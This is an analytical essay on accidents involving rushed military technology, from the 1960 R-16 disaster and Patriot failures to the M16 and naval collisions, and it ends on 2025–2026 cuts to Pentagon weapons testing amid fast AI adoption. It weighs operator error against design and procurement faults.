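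On 24 October 1963, three years to the day after the explosion, a fire in an underground silo at Baikonur that held one of Korolev's R-9 missiles killed seven soldiers and a civilian. Baikonur has since avoided launches on that date. Boltenko attributes the fire to a high concentration of oxygen, which can make things that barely smoulder in ordinary air burn fiercely. The R-9 came from a different bureau and did not use self-igniting propellants, so corrections to the R-16's control system could not have prevented the fire. A broader rule requiring someone to check for the hazard before people worked beside a missile might have prevented it. One fire is weak evidence about the safety of the whole range, but it shows that reforms after 1960 did not remove such dangers.

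### Deadline, procedure and rank

Because of the deadline, the missile was on the pad with known faults, the commission would not drain it, and people did several jobs at once. According to the forum post, the crews had worked for 72 hours without a break, and Yangel had decided against a practice missile for them to rehearse on. The engine fired because of poor procedure, since the commission had approved a reset with the power on. Well-rested engineers could have made the same mistake, but they would have been more likely to notice it.

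Nedelin's rank explains much of the death toll. If the spectators had been on the terrace, perhaps 100 people would have been in danger instead of 200 or more, and draining the missile would have spared those 100 too. Gerchik and the officer in charge of R-16 testing were responsible for clearing the pad, but they could not order their own commander to leave, and as chairman he was also the person they would have had to appeal to.

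Much of the evidence against Nedelin comes from survivors who shared the responsibility, such as Gerchik, and Nedelin did not live to answer them. Chertok, another source, worked for Korolev, Yangel's competitor. Nedelin's closest associates defended his presence at the pad as dedication. The commission's decision to repair the fuelled missile is harder to excuse, because the control panel had already set off the wrong explosives.

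Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2015), in *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster*, propose that the main cause was a systemic flaw in safety management, produced by cultural and political values. This helps explain why so few people objected. But the same political system had overseen years of troubled R-7 tests without a disaster on this scale. In October 1960, officials also had an anniversary deadline to meet, and the R-16 used propellants that ignited on contact with each other.

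The Soviet Union wanted the R-16 urgently because it had few missiles that could reach the United States, but the 7 November launch deadline that led to the deaths had no military purpose. A first test flight would not have put a usable missile into service, and waiting a month would still have left the programme more than six months ahead of the government's original date. The explosion delayed the next launch by more than three months.

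## Patriot air defence, 1991 to 2003 and since

Patriot, the US Army's main air defence system, failed in 1991 when a battery did not fire at an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In Iraq in 2003, when Patriot had been in service for 19 years, an American officer told crews to make their missile launchers ready, and one launcher fired a missile that killed a US Navy pilot. The officer did not know, or had forgotten, that the launchers would fire without a further order. The commission at Baikonur made a similar mistake in 1960, when it overlooked that a missile's batteries would be connected and a routine reset started a rocket engine.

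### How Patriot works

A Patriot battery has a radar, eight launchers and a control station in a van, where two people run the engagement. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains that the Army designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles over Europe. A battery was supposed to operate in one place for only a few hours to avoid detection.

The radar sends out pulses and picks up their reflections. The computer joins successive reflections from one object into a track, which gives the object's height, speed and direction. It then classifies the track by comparing it with stored descriptions of targets, such as ballistic missiles and missiles that home in on a radar's transmissions (anti-radiation missiles). The battery can also send out an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, to which a friendly aircraft automatically replies with a code. An aircraft that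 does not reply may be hostile, or its IFF equipment may be broken.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, which briefly defended the United States against nuclear missiles in the 1970s. Safeguard's computer ran almost the whole battle, which Hawley considers reasonable for a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence what it did.

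When Patriot entered service in January 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot first faced Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles. Scuds flew at about five times the speed of sound, too fast for people to take part in every step of an engagement.

### Dhahran, 25 February 1991

The Scud that hit an Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia killed 28 soldiers and wounded 98. Six Patriot batteries protected the area, but Alpha Battery, which was responsible for the nearby air base, did not fire. Its computer had been running for 100 hours, and its clock was wrong by about a third of a second.

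The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To turn the count into seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1. Binary arithmetic cannot express 0.1 exactly, just as decimals cannot express one third exactly. In binary, 0.1 is 0.000110011001100…, and the pattern repeats for ever. Patriot's computer stored numbers in 24 bits and dropped the rest, so its value for 0.1 was too small by about 0.000000095. Arnold (1996), in *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, multiplies this by the number of tenths of a second in 100 hours:

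100 × 60 × 60 × 10 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

The GAO report gives the Scud's speed as about 1,676 metres per second, so the missile travels about 570 metres in 0.34 seconds. The report puts that distance at 687 metres, which implies a speed about a fifth higher.

The error mattered because Patriot tracked a target by predicting its position. After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the target's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate where it would be next. The radar then processed signals only from a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the Scud was outside the gate, Patriot lost it.

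| Hours since the computer last restarted | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 (target lost beyond about this point) |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

*Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992) explains that the failure resulted from an incomplete software change as well as from rounding. To predict a missile's position, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses. If both pulse times are 0.34 seconds too early, subtracting one from the other cancels the error. During the Gulf deployment, programmers added a more accurate way of converting the clock time, but they did not put it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and the 0.34-second error no longer cancelled.

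The Army had two weeks' warning of the fault. US commanders had decided against attaching data recorders to their Patriots, for fear that the recorders would shut the system down, but Israeli commanders used them. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20% after eight hours of running. Patriot lost a Scud at a shift of 50%, which it would reach after about 20 hours if the shift grew in proportion to running time. Nobody at the office did this calculation, because officials assumed that other users did not run their systems for so long. They corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was.

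According to GAO, the corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), which draws on Army documents, puts its arrival in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both could be true if the tape then took two days to reach Dhahran. Installing it would have shut the battery down for an hour or two. Restarting the computer, which reset the clock to zero, took at most 90 seconds.

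Hurry contributed to this failure. Patriot had never been used against Scuds, and the Army changed its software six times during the conflict. An endurance test of a few days would probably have revealed the fault, but the Army ran one only afterwards. It seems to have skipped the test mainly because it expected batteries to keep moving, and less because it lacked time. In Saudi Arabia, however, they stayed in one place to guard airfields and ports.

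Holding Patriot back would have left those places with no defence against Scuds, since no other country or service had a working anti-missile system. How much protection they would have lost is uncertain, because Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. Restarting the system every eight hours would have made it unnecessary to hold Patriot back.

### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

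The United States and its allies deployed up to 62 Patriot fire units when they invaded Iraq in 2003. The units' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles.

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The aircraft had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, a 2004 report by Britain's Ministry of Defence, reconstructs what the battery's operators saw. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) request and got no reply. They fired, as their rules of engagement for self-defence allowed.

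Patriot's description of an anti-radiation missile covered so many types in use around the world that a descending Tornado also fit it. The British board thought the description should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The operators' communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area, and they lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. That left only Mode 4, the encrypted form. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) identifies this dependence on one means of identification as a central weakness. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, and its cockpit gave no warning of such a failure. If so,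 the missing Mode 1 codes may have made no difference.

The British board says the operators had about one minute to decide, and that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The board's figure is more convincing because the board had witness statements and the Tornado's data recorder, while Hawley gives his figure only in passing, in a sentence about ballistic missiles.

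### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi one and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. Ding's *Machine Failing* says the missile destroyed the battery, but a pilot quoted there says only that the Patriots were "now down one radar". The same pilot complained that aircrews had no idea where the Patriots were and that the batteries were "locking us up on a regular basis".

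After the Tornado incident, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode without firing, which gave people a second look at each target. About a week after the F-16 incident, a Patriot screen showed an incoming ballistic missile, but it was a false track created by radar interference. Ding, citing the physicist Theodore Postol, explains that Patriot radars close to each other could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft.

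The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The PAC-3, the newest type of Patriot missile, switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. This missile's seeker detected a Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the missile hit the aircraft, killing the pilot. Hawley does not believe the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

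Operators have very little time to decide whether to fire a Patriot at a ballistic missile, but they can abort the Patriot in flight. An Army board decided that the director had enough evidence to abort, and recommended a reprimand from a general. Hawley thinks the board's finding was hindsight bias and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Getting that approval usually takes too long for a unit to stop a ballistic missile, so Patriot was in effect out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot defended.

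### What the inquiries found

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. They certainly stopped eight and probably the ninth, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths.

The Board found three weaknesses related to the friendly fire. First, Mode 4 IFF (identification friend or foe) performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Second, air defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot operated largely automatically, and crews were trained to trust its software. This suited an attack by many missiles at once, but in Iraq there were 41,000 friendly flights and nine enemy missiles.

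With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very accurate system will misidentify some. If each of 60 fire units could have observed each of 41,000 flights, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. An error rate of one in 100,000 would have produced about 25 false alarms, nearly three times the number of real missiles. The true number of observations was smaller because no battery covered the whole theatre, but a high proportion of alarms would still have been false.

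The Army Research Laboratory began its own study in 2004, after Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team concluded that vigilance was only part of the problem. Designers had automated whatever they could and left people to supervise the rest, without checking whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army neither fully corrected the fault nor taught crews about it.

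The British board listed eight contributing factors, including the missile criteria, the crew's training, the missing communications link, the Tornado's IFF and the route it had to fly. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the accident had no single cause. The board did not criticise the operators, who had followed their rules.

### Was the friendly fire rate 18% or 25%?

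Both figures are in use, and they count different things.

| Measure | Friendly fire incidents | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US Patriots | 2 | 11 | 18% |
| The same, plus the F-16's attack on a battery | 3 | 12 | 25% |
| Friendly aircraft shot down, per coalition flight | 2 | 41,000 | 0.005% |

Hawley gives 18% and Ding gives 25%. Hawley's figure better measures how often Patriot fired at the wrong target, because in the F-16 case Patriot was the target. Both figures depend on how many missiles Iraq launched, so neither shows how dangerous Patriot was to aircrews. If Iraq had launched 90 missiles and Patriot had shot down the same two aircraft, the rate would have been about 2%, but the same three airmen would have died.

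### Too much trust, or too little say?

Hawley blames the 2003 accidents on too much trust in the machine and too little expertise in its operators. After the Gulf War, he writes, the Army was "very full of itself regarding Patriot", cut training and put less experienced people in its crews. The Army's own board criticised training that consisted of "rote drills". In a 1992 paper, Hawley had warned about using the automatic mode. A senior warrant officer on the investigating team told him in 2004 that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Because he wrote it before the accidents, it is better evidence than a judgment made afterwards, but its warning was general and could not have predicted when the accidents would happen or how many there would be.

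The F/A-18 case supports Hawley most clearly, because a director who knew exactly how the system behaved would not have given that order. The Tornado case gives him some support, because operators taught to expect false alarms might have used part of their minute to wait. Waiting would have been risky if the missile had been real, but none of the 11 US engagements was against a real anti-radiation missile.

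Later tests also suggest that training mattered. In 2006 the Army tried out new software meant to correct the problems of 2003, and crews still shot down friendly aircraft too often in the exercises. Hawley's team had warned beforehand that training was going badly. But the new software may also have been hard to use, so the tests do not separate the two explanations.

Ding looks further back, as part of a wider theory that military accidents often begin in how contractors develop software. In 1985 the Army hired Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, to modernise the software. Raytheon used a "waterfall" process, which fixes requirements at the start and gathers users' feedback only near the end, when it is too late to change the basic design. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have helped much, because crews had too little time and information to overrule the computer.

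Dhahran fits this account well, since the people responsible for the software did not know how long crews left it running. The overly broad missile criteria fit too, because users could have pointed out which weapons Iraq had. But Ding attributes the IFF problem to Raytheon's technology, while the Defense Science Board described it as a weakness that went beyond Patriot. Software development also cannot explain why a battery went into action without its communications equipment, or why the Tornado's IFF failed without warning. Ding accepts that the ghost tracks would have been hard to discover during development.

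The British estimate of one minute weakens Ding's doubts about experienced crews, at least for the Tornado. His argument about information is stronger, because experience could not have given those operators the wider air picture. Hawley also criticises the waterfall process, and Ding relies on his work, so their accounts overlap. They disagree mainly about whether better crews could have made up for the design.

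Patriot has since gained a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement, as Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The Army also began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still not much longer, that people still left crew positions before mastering them, and that incidents like those of 2003 still happened in tests.

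### How much was hurry in 2003

Complacency after 1991 explains the friendly fire of 2003 better than rushed deployment does. The Army's tests and exercises had revealed the IFF and classification problems, and the Army had years to act on them. Ding cites a 1983 report by government auditors that the Army had thought it necessary to go ahead with producing Patriot despite major problems in tests. The Army was hurrying then, but nothing shows that those problems caused the accidents 20 years later.

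Rushed deployment played a smaller and more literal part in the Tornado's loss, since the battery went on duty before its communications equipment arrived. The Army could have barred the battery from firing in self-defence until it had a proper link to headquarters. Iraq fired so few missiles that this would probably have done little harm, but the operators would have borne the risk, and commanders could not be sure beforehand how Iraq would fight.

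Caution about firing at ballistic missiles would have carried a greater risk. If the Air Force had insisted on approving every shot from the first day, Patriots might not have stopped some of the nine missiles they did, and coalition commanders feared that Iraqi missiles might carry chemical warheads. A better precaution would have been to make sure that every director knew what "ready" meant in automatic mode.

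### Friendly fire since 2024

American forces and their allies have continued to shoot down friendly aircraft. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) lists several cases. In December 2024 the Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18. In March 2026, in the first days of the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service also lists all three as friendly fire losses. All six crew members ejected safely. *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (CBS News, 2026) reports that an Iranian missile brought down another jet flown by one of the pilots about a month later.

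On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile threats to ships and American forces. The pilot ejected and survived. Two days later US Central Command said its preliminary assessment was "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The same day, the Pentagon said it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". A full investigation is under way.

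Nobody has established that a fault in automation caused any of these losses. The Gettysburg carries Aegis, the same kind of combat system the Vincennes had, but that alone does not show that the system misled the crew. The reports on the F-15Es say only that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down, which is not evidence against Patriot.

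## Blaming crews for faults in the design, 1943 to 2025

After a Patriot battery shot down a Navy F/A-18 in 2003, an Army board blamed the officer who gave the order, while John Hawley blamed the Army's training. Investigators have had to choose between blaming operators and blaming their training or equipment since at least 1943, when a psychologist noticed that pilots who kept making the same mistake were all using similar levers. The choice matters when equipment is rushed into service, because engineers can fix faults that appear in use only if somebody believes the users who report them.

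### Wheels and flaps

Pilots extend an aircraft's wing flaps to fly slowly enough to land, and retract them after landing. During the Second World War, crews of the P-47 fighter and the B-17 and B-25 bombers often retracted the wheels instead. Lieutenant Alphonse Chapanis, the only psychologist at the Army's Wright Field in Ohio, investigated in 1943. *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997) recounts that he immediately noticed that the flap and wheel controls were side by side and nearly identical. On the C-47 transport the controls were separated and worked differently, and C-47 copilots never made the mistake.

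To fix this, Chapanis put a small rubber-tyred wheel on the end of the wheel control and a wedge on the flap control, so pilots could tell them apart by touch. Roscoe writes that crews of the modified aircraft stopped retracting their wheels after landing. He relied largely on memory and letters and gives no accident counts, and Walsh (2022), in *How Psychologists Helped Make Today’s Planes Safer*, says only that the change "virtually eliminated" the confusion. The C-47 is stronger evidence that the design was at fault. The same service trained its crews and they did not make the mistake, so poor training could hardly explain why the other crews did.

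Few people had studied such problems before. Fitts (1947) wrote in *Psychological Research on Equipment Design* that engineers had concentrated on mechanical efficiency and lacked data about operators, while psychologists had studied how to choose and train men for existing equipment.

In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones analysed 460 errors in operating aircraft controls, which they had collected through interviews and written reports. Walsh quotes their conclusion that practically all Army pilots, whatever their experience or skill, sometimes made such errors. For a companion study, the Air Materiel Command's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), researchers collected 270 errors in reading instruments by asking people to describe one in detail. This method revealed errors that had never led to an accident or inquiry, but it could not show how many errors pilots made per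 flight, and it left out pilots whose errors had killed them.

The newspaper story *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes* blamed pilots in its headline, even though half the errors in the Air Force study it describes consisted of using the wrong control. The study was probably the one by Fitts and Jones. Confusing the flap and wheel controls accounted for one error in eight, and Chapanis had already found a way to prevent it.

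### The M16 in Vietnam

The M16 was a light rifle made by Colt. In December 1965 the American commander in Vietnam asked for it urgently, and the Army sent it before it had enough cleaning equipment or trained supervisors. Many of the rifles jammed. Soldiers complained in letters to their parents, who passed the letters on to members of Congress, according to an article on the history site Bunk. A subcommittee under Representative Richard Ichord investigated, and its findings appeared in October 1967 in the House Armed Services Committee's *Report of the Special Subcommittee on the M-16 Rifle Program* (1967). An Army panel checked the findings against more than 3,500 documents and accepted 14 of the first 22, according to the U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968).

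The M16 uses gas from one shot to load the next. As the bullet passes a small hole in the barrel, gas escapes through the hole and drives back the bolt, which pulls out the empty brass case. Firing makes the case swell against the chamber walls, and the case loosens as the pressure falls. Early rifles used a powder made of tiny tubes, but in 1964 the Army switched to ball powder, made of tiny spheres. Dean Roxby explains in Small Arms Review that ball powder kept the pressure higher near the muzzle. The rifle fired faster and broke more parts, and the bolt often pulled on a case that was still gripping the chamber.

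The Army panel agreed that ball powder had caused most of the malfunctions, but it attributed the worst kind, a spent cartridge case stuck in the chamber, to poor cleaning, worn parts and corroded chambers. The corrosion was partly a design problem, because the early chambers had no chromium lining to protect them from Vietnam's humidity.

In March 1964 Colt warned the committee coordinating the rifle programme that ball powder made the M16 fire faster than its specification allowed. More than half of Colt's rifles would have failed the acceptance test with ball powder, so the Army let the company run the test with only the older powder. By September 1966 American forces had fired about 99 million rounds in Vietnam, 89 million of them loaded with ball powder. The Army panel agreed with the subcommittee's finding that officials had knowingly accepted rifles that would not pass the approved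 test. It also wrote that adequate tests before the switch would have revealed the problem.

Cleaning equipment was late too. The rifle's designer and an Air Force shooting unit had asked for a chamber brush, and the project manager forwarded the request in June 1963. The Army did not order the brushes until May 1966. In February 1968 some riflemen in Vietnam still had none, although the country had plenty.

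Time's *Defense Powder Pains* explains that the Army's ball powder left a residue that clogged the moving parts. Soldiers had to clean this off, and many had no chamber brush, so poor cleaning was not simply their fault.

The Ichord subcommittee agreed that cleaning was vital, but it blamed commanders for not supervising it or handing out cleaning equipment. It also said the failure to correct the ammunition "borders on criminal negligence". The Army panel rejected this charge because it found no wilful negligence. That does not fully answer the charge, because people can be negligent without meaning to be. Bartocci, also in Small Arms Review, accuses the Army's weapons specialists of outright negligence.

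The main remedies were a new buffer, which slowed the bolt, and a chromium-plated chamber, which cost 93 cents per rifle. The last column of this table assumes that malfunctions are independent, but in practice a dirty rifle would jam repeatedly.

| Rifles | Malfunctions per 1,000 rounds | Chance of at least one in a 20-round magazine |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1962, highest rate | 14 | 25% |
| 1962–63 evaluation, before ball powder | 3.0 | 6% |
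| 1968, with the remedies in production | 3.4 | 7% |
| Time's figure for jams with the new buffer | 0.25 | 0.5% |

The first three rates come from the Army panel and cover all malfunctions, including minor ones, which may be why Time's figure is so much lower. None of them covers the rifles of 1966, so they cannot show how much the remedies helped. The 1968 rate was about the same as the rate before the Army changed the powder. The high early rate contradicts the subcommittee's view that the M16 had been excellent and reliable as first developed.

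Hurry explains why units received the rifle before their officers and sergeants knew how to maintain it. It explains the problems with the powder and the brush less well, because the Army had changed the powder about a year and a half before the urgent request and had known about the brush for two and a half years. The Army panel thought the quick introduction had been worthwhile, because the extra firepower helped units repel attacks despite the malfunctions. Even if the panel was right, testing the rifles with the ammunition soldiers used would have caused little delay.

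### The Vincennes and the McCain

On 3 July 1988 radar operators on USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the Aegis system's data showed it climbing. Official investigators mainly blamed human error under stress. In *Machine Failing*, Ding focuses instead on the displays, which didn't indicate whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch pads.

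Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had asked for such an indicator in the mid-1970s. He had used earlier versions of the system on ships in the Vietnam War. He remembers screaming at his boss to listen to him or fire him. He also recalls that the Navy discussed the software requirements with RCA in a single meeting that lasted a few hours.

The indicator might not have helped. According to a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Dotterway, Aegis may have changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American aircraft landing on a distant carrier. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have received figures for an aircraft that really was descending. An indicator would then have made them more confident in their mistake. This would still be a design fault, since Aegis did not warn them that the number had changed, but it would need a different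 fix.

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. About an hour earlier its captain had switched the steering system to a backup mode, which removed some safeguards and let several stations take control. The crew became confused about which station controlled each propeller. The system had touch screens instead of mechanical throttles, which sailors can feel as they move them. Operators told investigators that they regularly turned off the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident.

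The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates civilian accidents, concluded that the design had made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but held nobody responsible for the software. When it later asked crews about the controls, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical ones. In 2019 it announced that the original contractor, Northrop Grumman, would simplify the touch screens and add physical throttles.

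### Did the accident begin at sea or in the contract?

Ding offers his theory as an alternative to two older ones. Normal accidents theory holds that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that their parts interact in unexpected ways and trouble spreads quickly. On this view, the fast central control needed to stop trouble conflicts with the freedom to act that people on the spot need to understand it. High reliability theory is more hopeful, drawing on organisations that run dangerous equipment safely, such as the Navy's nuclear-powered carriers, by learning from failures and listening to experienced staff.

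Ding objects that both theories focus on what happens after a service has fielded a system, and so overlook the late use of operators' feedback, which he also blames for the Patriot accidents. The McCain fits his own theory well, because the Navy did not consult its own experts on how to design equipment for users. It is also an awkward case for high reliability theory, which values letting experienced operators work around procedures. The captain had grown used to the backup mode partly because he did not understand some of the automatic functions, and the backup mode made the ship less safe.

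Ding also describes a success, the software that the Air Force used to plan flights during the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. It came from Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that develops programs through repeated trials with users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the team fixed it within 12 hours. But this was one mission, and a failure would have disrupted flights without firing a weapon at anybody. Ding's cases also cannot show how many systems built the old way have never had a serious accident.

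He thinks fixed, step-by-step procurement may suit hardware better, because hardware faults are easier to predict. The M16 is evidence against this. It contained no software, yet the Army did not act on what users and the manufacturer reported until the rifle was in combat.

### Why users get the blame

Investigators start with the last person who could have prevented the accident, who is usually at the controls. Ding counted more than 70 references to the captain in the Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes, and none to the manufacturer, RCA. A report on a decision to fire will naturally mention the man who made it, but leaving out the manufacturer is harder to justify. Military boards are also reluctant to accuse procurement officials, which shifts more of the blame to crews.

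The definition of failure can also shield a design from blame. If software fails only when it does not meet its specification, then software that meets its specification but confuses its users has not failed. The Navy could therefore write that the McCain's software had performed perfectly.

The choice of remedies also encourages organizations to blame crews. Fitts and Jones noted that mechanical failures customarily went to engineers, and pilots' errors to the people in charge of selection and training. Once a board had called an accident pilot error, nobody had a reason to send it to the engineers. Roscoe points out that better design can produce the largest improvements, but that managers can change training more easily. Similarly, a navy can replace a captain in a week but needs years to replace a steering system.

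The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the result a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. The idea fits the Patriot crews of 2003 well, and it fits the submarine captains whom the Bureau of Ordnance blamed for its torpedoes' failures fairly well. It fits the captain of the Vincennes less closely, because he had the authority to hold fire.

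### When users are at fault

Crews do make mistakes that better equipment would not have prevented. The Army panel found soldiers in Vietnam who oiled their ammunition. In November 1966 the rifle's project manager warned the Marines about the problems the Army had found and offered them a technical team, which they refused. The sailors on the McCain's bridge were badly short of sleep and had too little training on the steering system. A senior officer on the Vincennes was uncomfortable with computers and, according to a colleague, stuck notes on his screen.

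Blaming the design for everything can leave other problems uncorrected. It is also too easy, because after any accident somebody can think of an indicator that would have helped. Design changes can cause new problems. In a chapter of Fitts's book, Joseph Weitz asks whether moving a control or changing its shape interferes with habits a pilot learned on another aircraft. When testers in Panama fired M16s with the new chamber and ball powder, more rounds failed to fire because carbon had built up around the firing pin.

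### Telling the two apart

Four questions help to separate a design fault from a user's error.

| Case | Did many trained users have the problem? | Was it rarer with different equipment? | Did anyone warn of it? | Did a redesign reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels raised after landing | Yes | Yes, on the C-47 | Unknown | Yes |
| M16 jams | Yes | Yes, with the older powder | Yes, from 1964 | Yes |
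| Vincennes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, in the 1970s | Unknown |
| McCain | Probably | Unknown | Partly, since the touch screen conflicted with Pentagon standards | Unknown |

The second and fourth questions provide the best evidence because they compare similar people using different equipment. An earlier warning is weaker evidence, because RCA's engineers must have asked for many features that nobody remembers, since no accident followed when they did not get them.

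The evidence in the table against the design is strong for the M16 and the cockpit levers. It is weaker for the two ships, where a single crew made the fatal mistake in each case. It would be stronger if other trained crews, given the same displays and the four minutes that the Vincennes had, often made the same error in a simulator. If nearly all of them got it right, investigators would have better reason to look at the crew.

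Often either a redesign or better training would have prevented the accident. The choice then depends on how soon each can help and how long its effect lasts. Once Chapanis's rubber wheel was on a lever, it helped every later pilot of that aircraft, while instructors have to teach each new crew. But training can start sooner. After the hearings, the Army ordered four hours of M16 instruction for supervisors at all its training centres, which it could provide while the factories were still producing plated chambers.

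## Military AI fielded at speed, 2023 to December 2026

Telling a design fault from a user's mistake requires test records and people whose job is to collect them. Since May 2025 the Pentagon has had fewer such people, while its leaders have ordered the armed forces to adopt AI as fast as they can. In February 2026 the United States went to war with Iran and used an AI-assisted targeting system. On the first day, a strike hit a primary school and killed at least 150 people. Officials and investigators disagree about how much the AI had to do with the strike.

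### Fewer people to check the tests

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, independently judges whether new weapons work in the field. The services have their own test teams, and the office sets policy and oversees major programmes. On 27 May 2025 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered it to drop every function not required by law. He cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

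Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* reports that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military members before the order. Cutting it to 30 civilians therefore meant a loss of 52, not the 96 implied by the earlier figures. By September 2025 staffing had risen to 45 positions. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year. An office of 94 people is unlikely to cost that much, so contractors' work probably accounted for most of the expected saving.

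Hegseth said the office's extra functions slowed the delivery of weapons. In November 2025 he described his general approach: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He would accept a greater chance that a new weapon has faults in return for a smaller chance that troops have to fight without it. That can be worthwhile, as it was for the Liberty ships. But cutting the people who oversee tests mainly lowers the chance that a test reveals a defect. It gets a weapon to the troops sooner only if the office was delaying it.

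GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) covers the effects. The office had 237 to 266 programmes on its oversight list in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024, then 173 in 2025. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finished testing or cancellation. The remaining staff told the auditors that they now handled more weapons, often outside their expertise, and lacked people who understood electronic warfare. GAO warned that weapons might reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" but confirmed no such case. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because an office with fewer staff is less likely to document a shortfall.

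The biggest gap in oversight is in the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast route that skips many of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 such programmes, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Its staff warned that the military services could use fast routes to avoid tests that the law requires. The reorganisation also closed the directorate that dealt with emerging technologies.

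### A 30-day target

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War (2026). He wanted the newest commercial AI models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He listed "test and evaluation" as one of the "blockers" that slow work down. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

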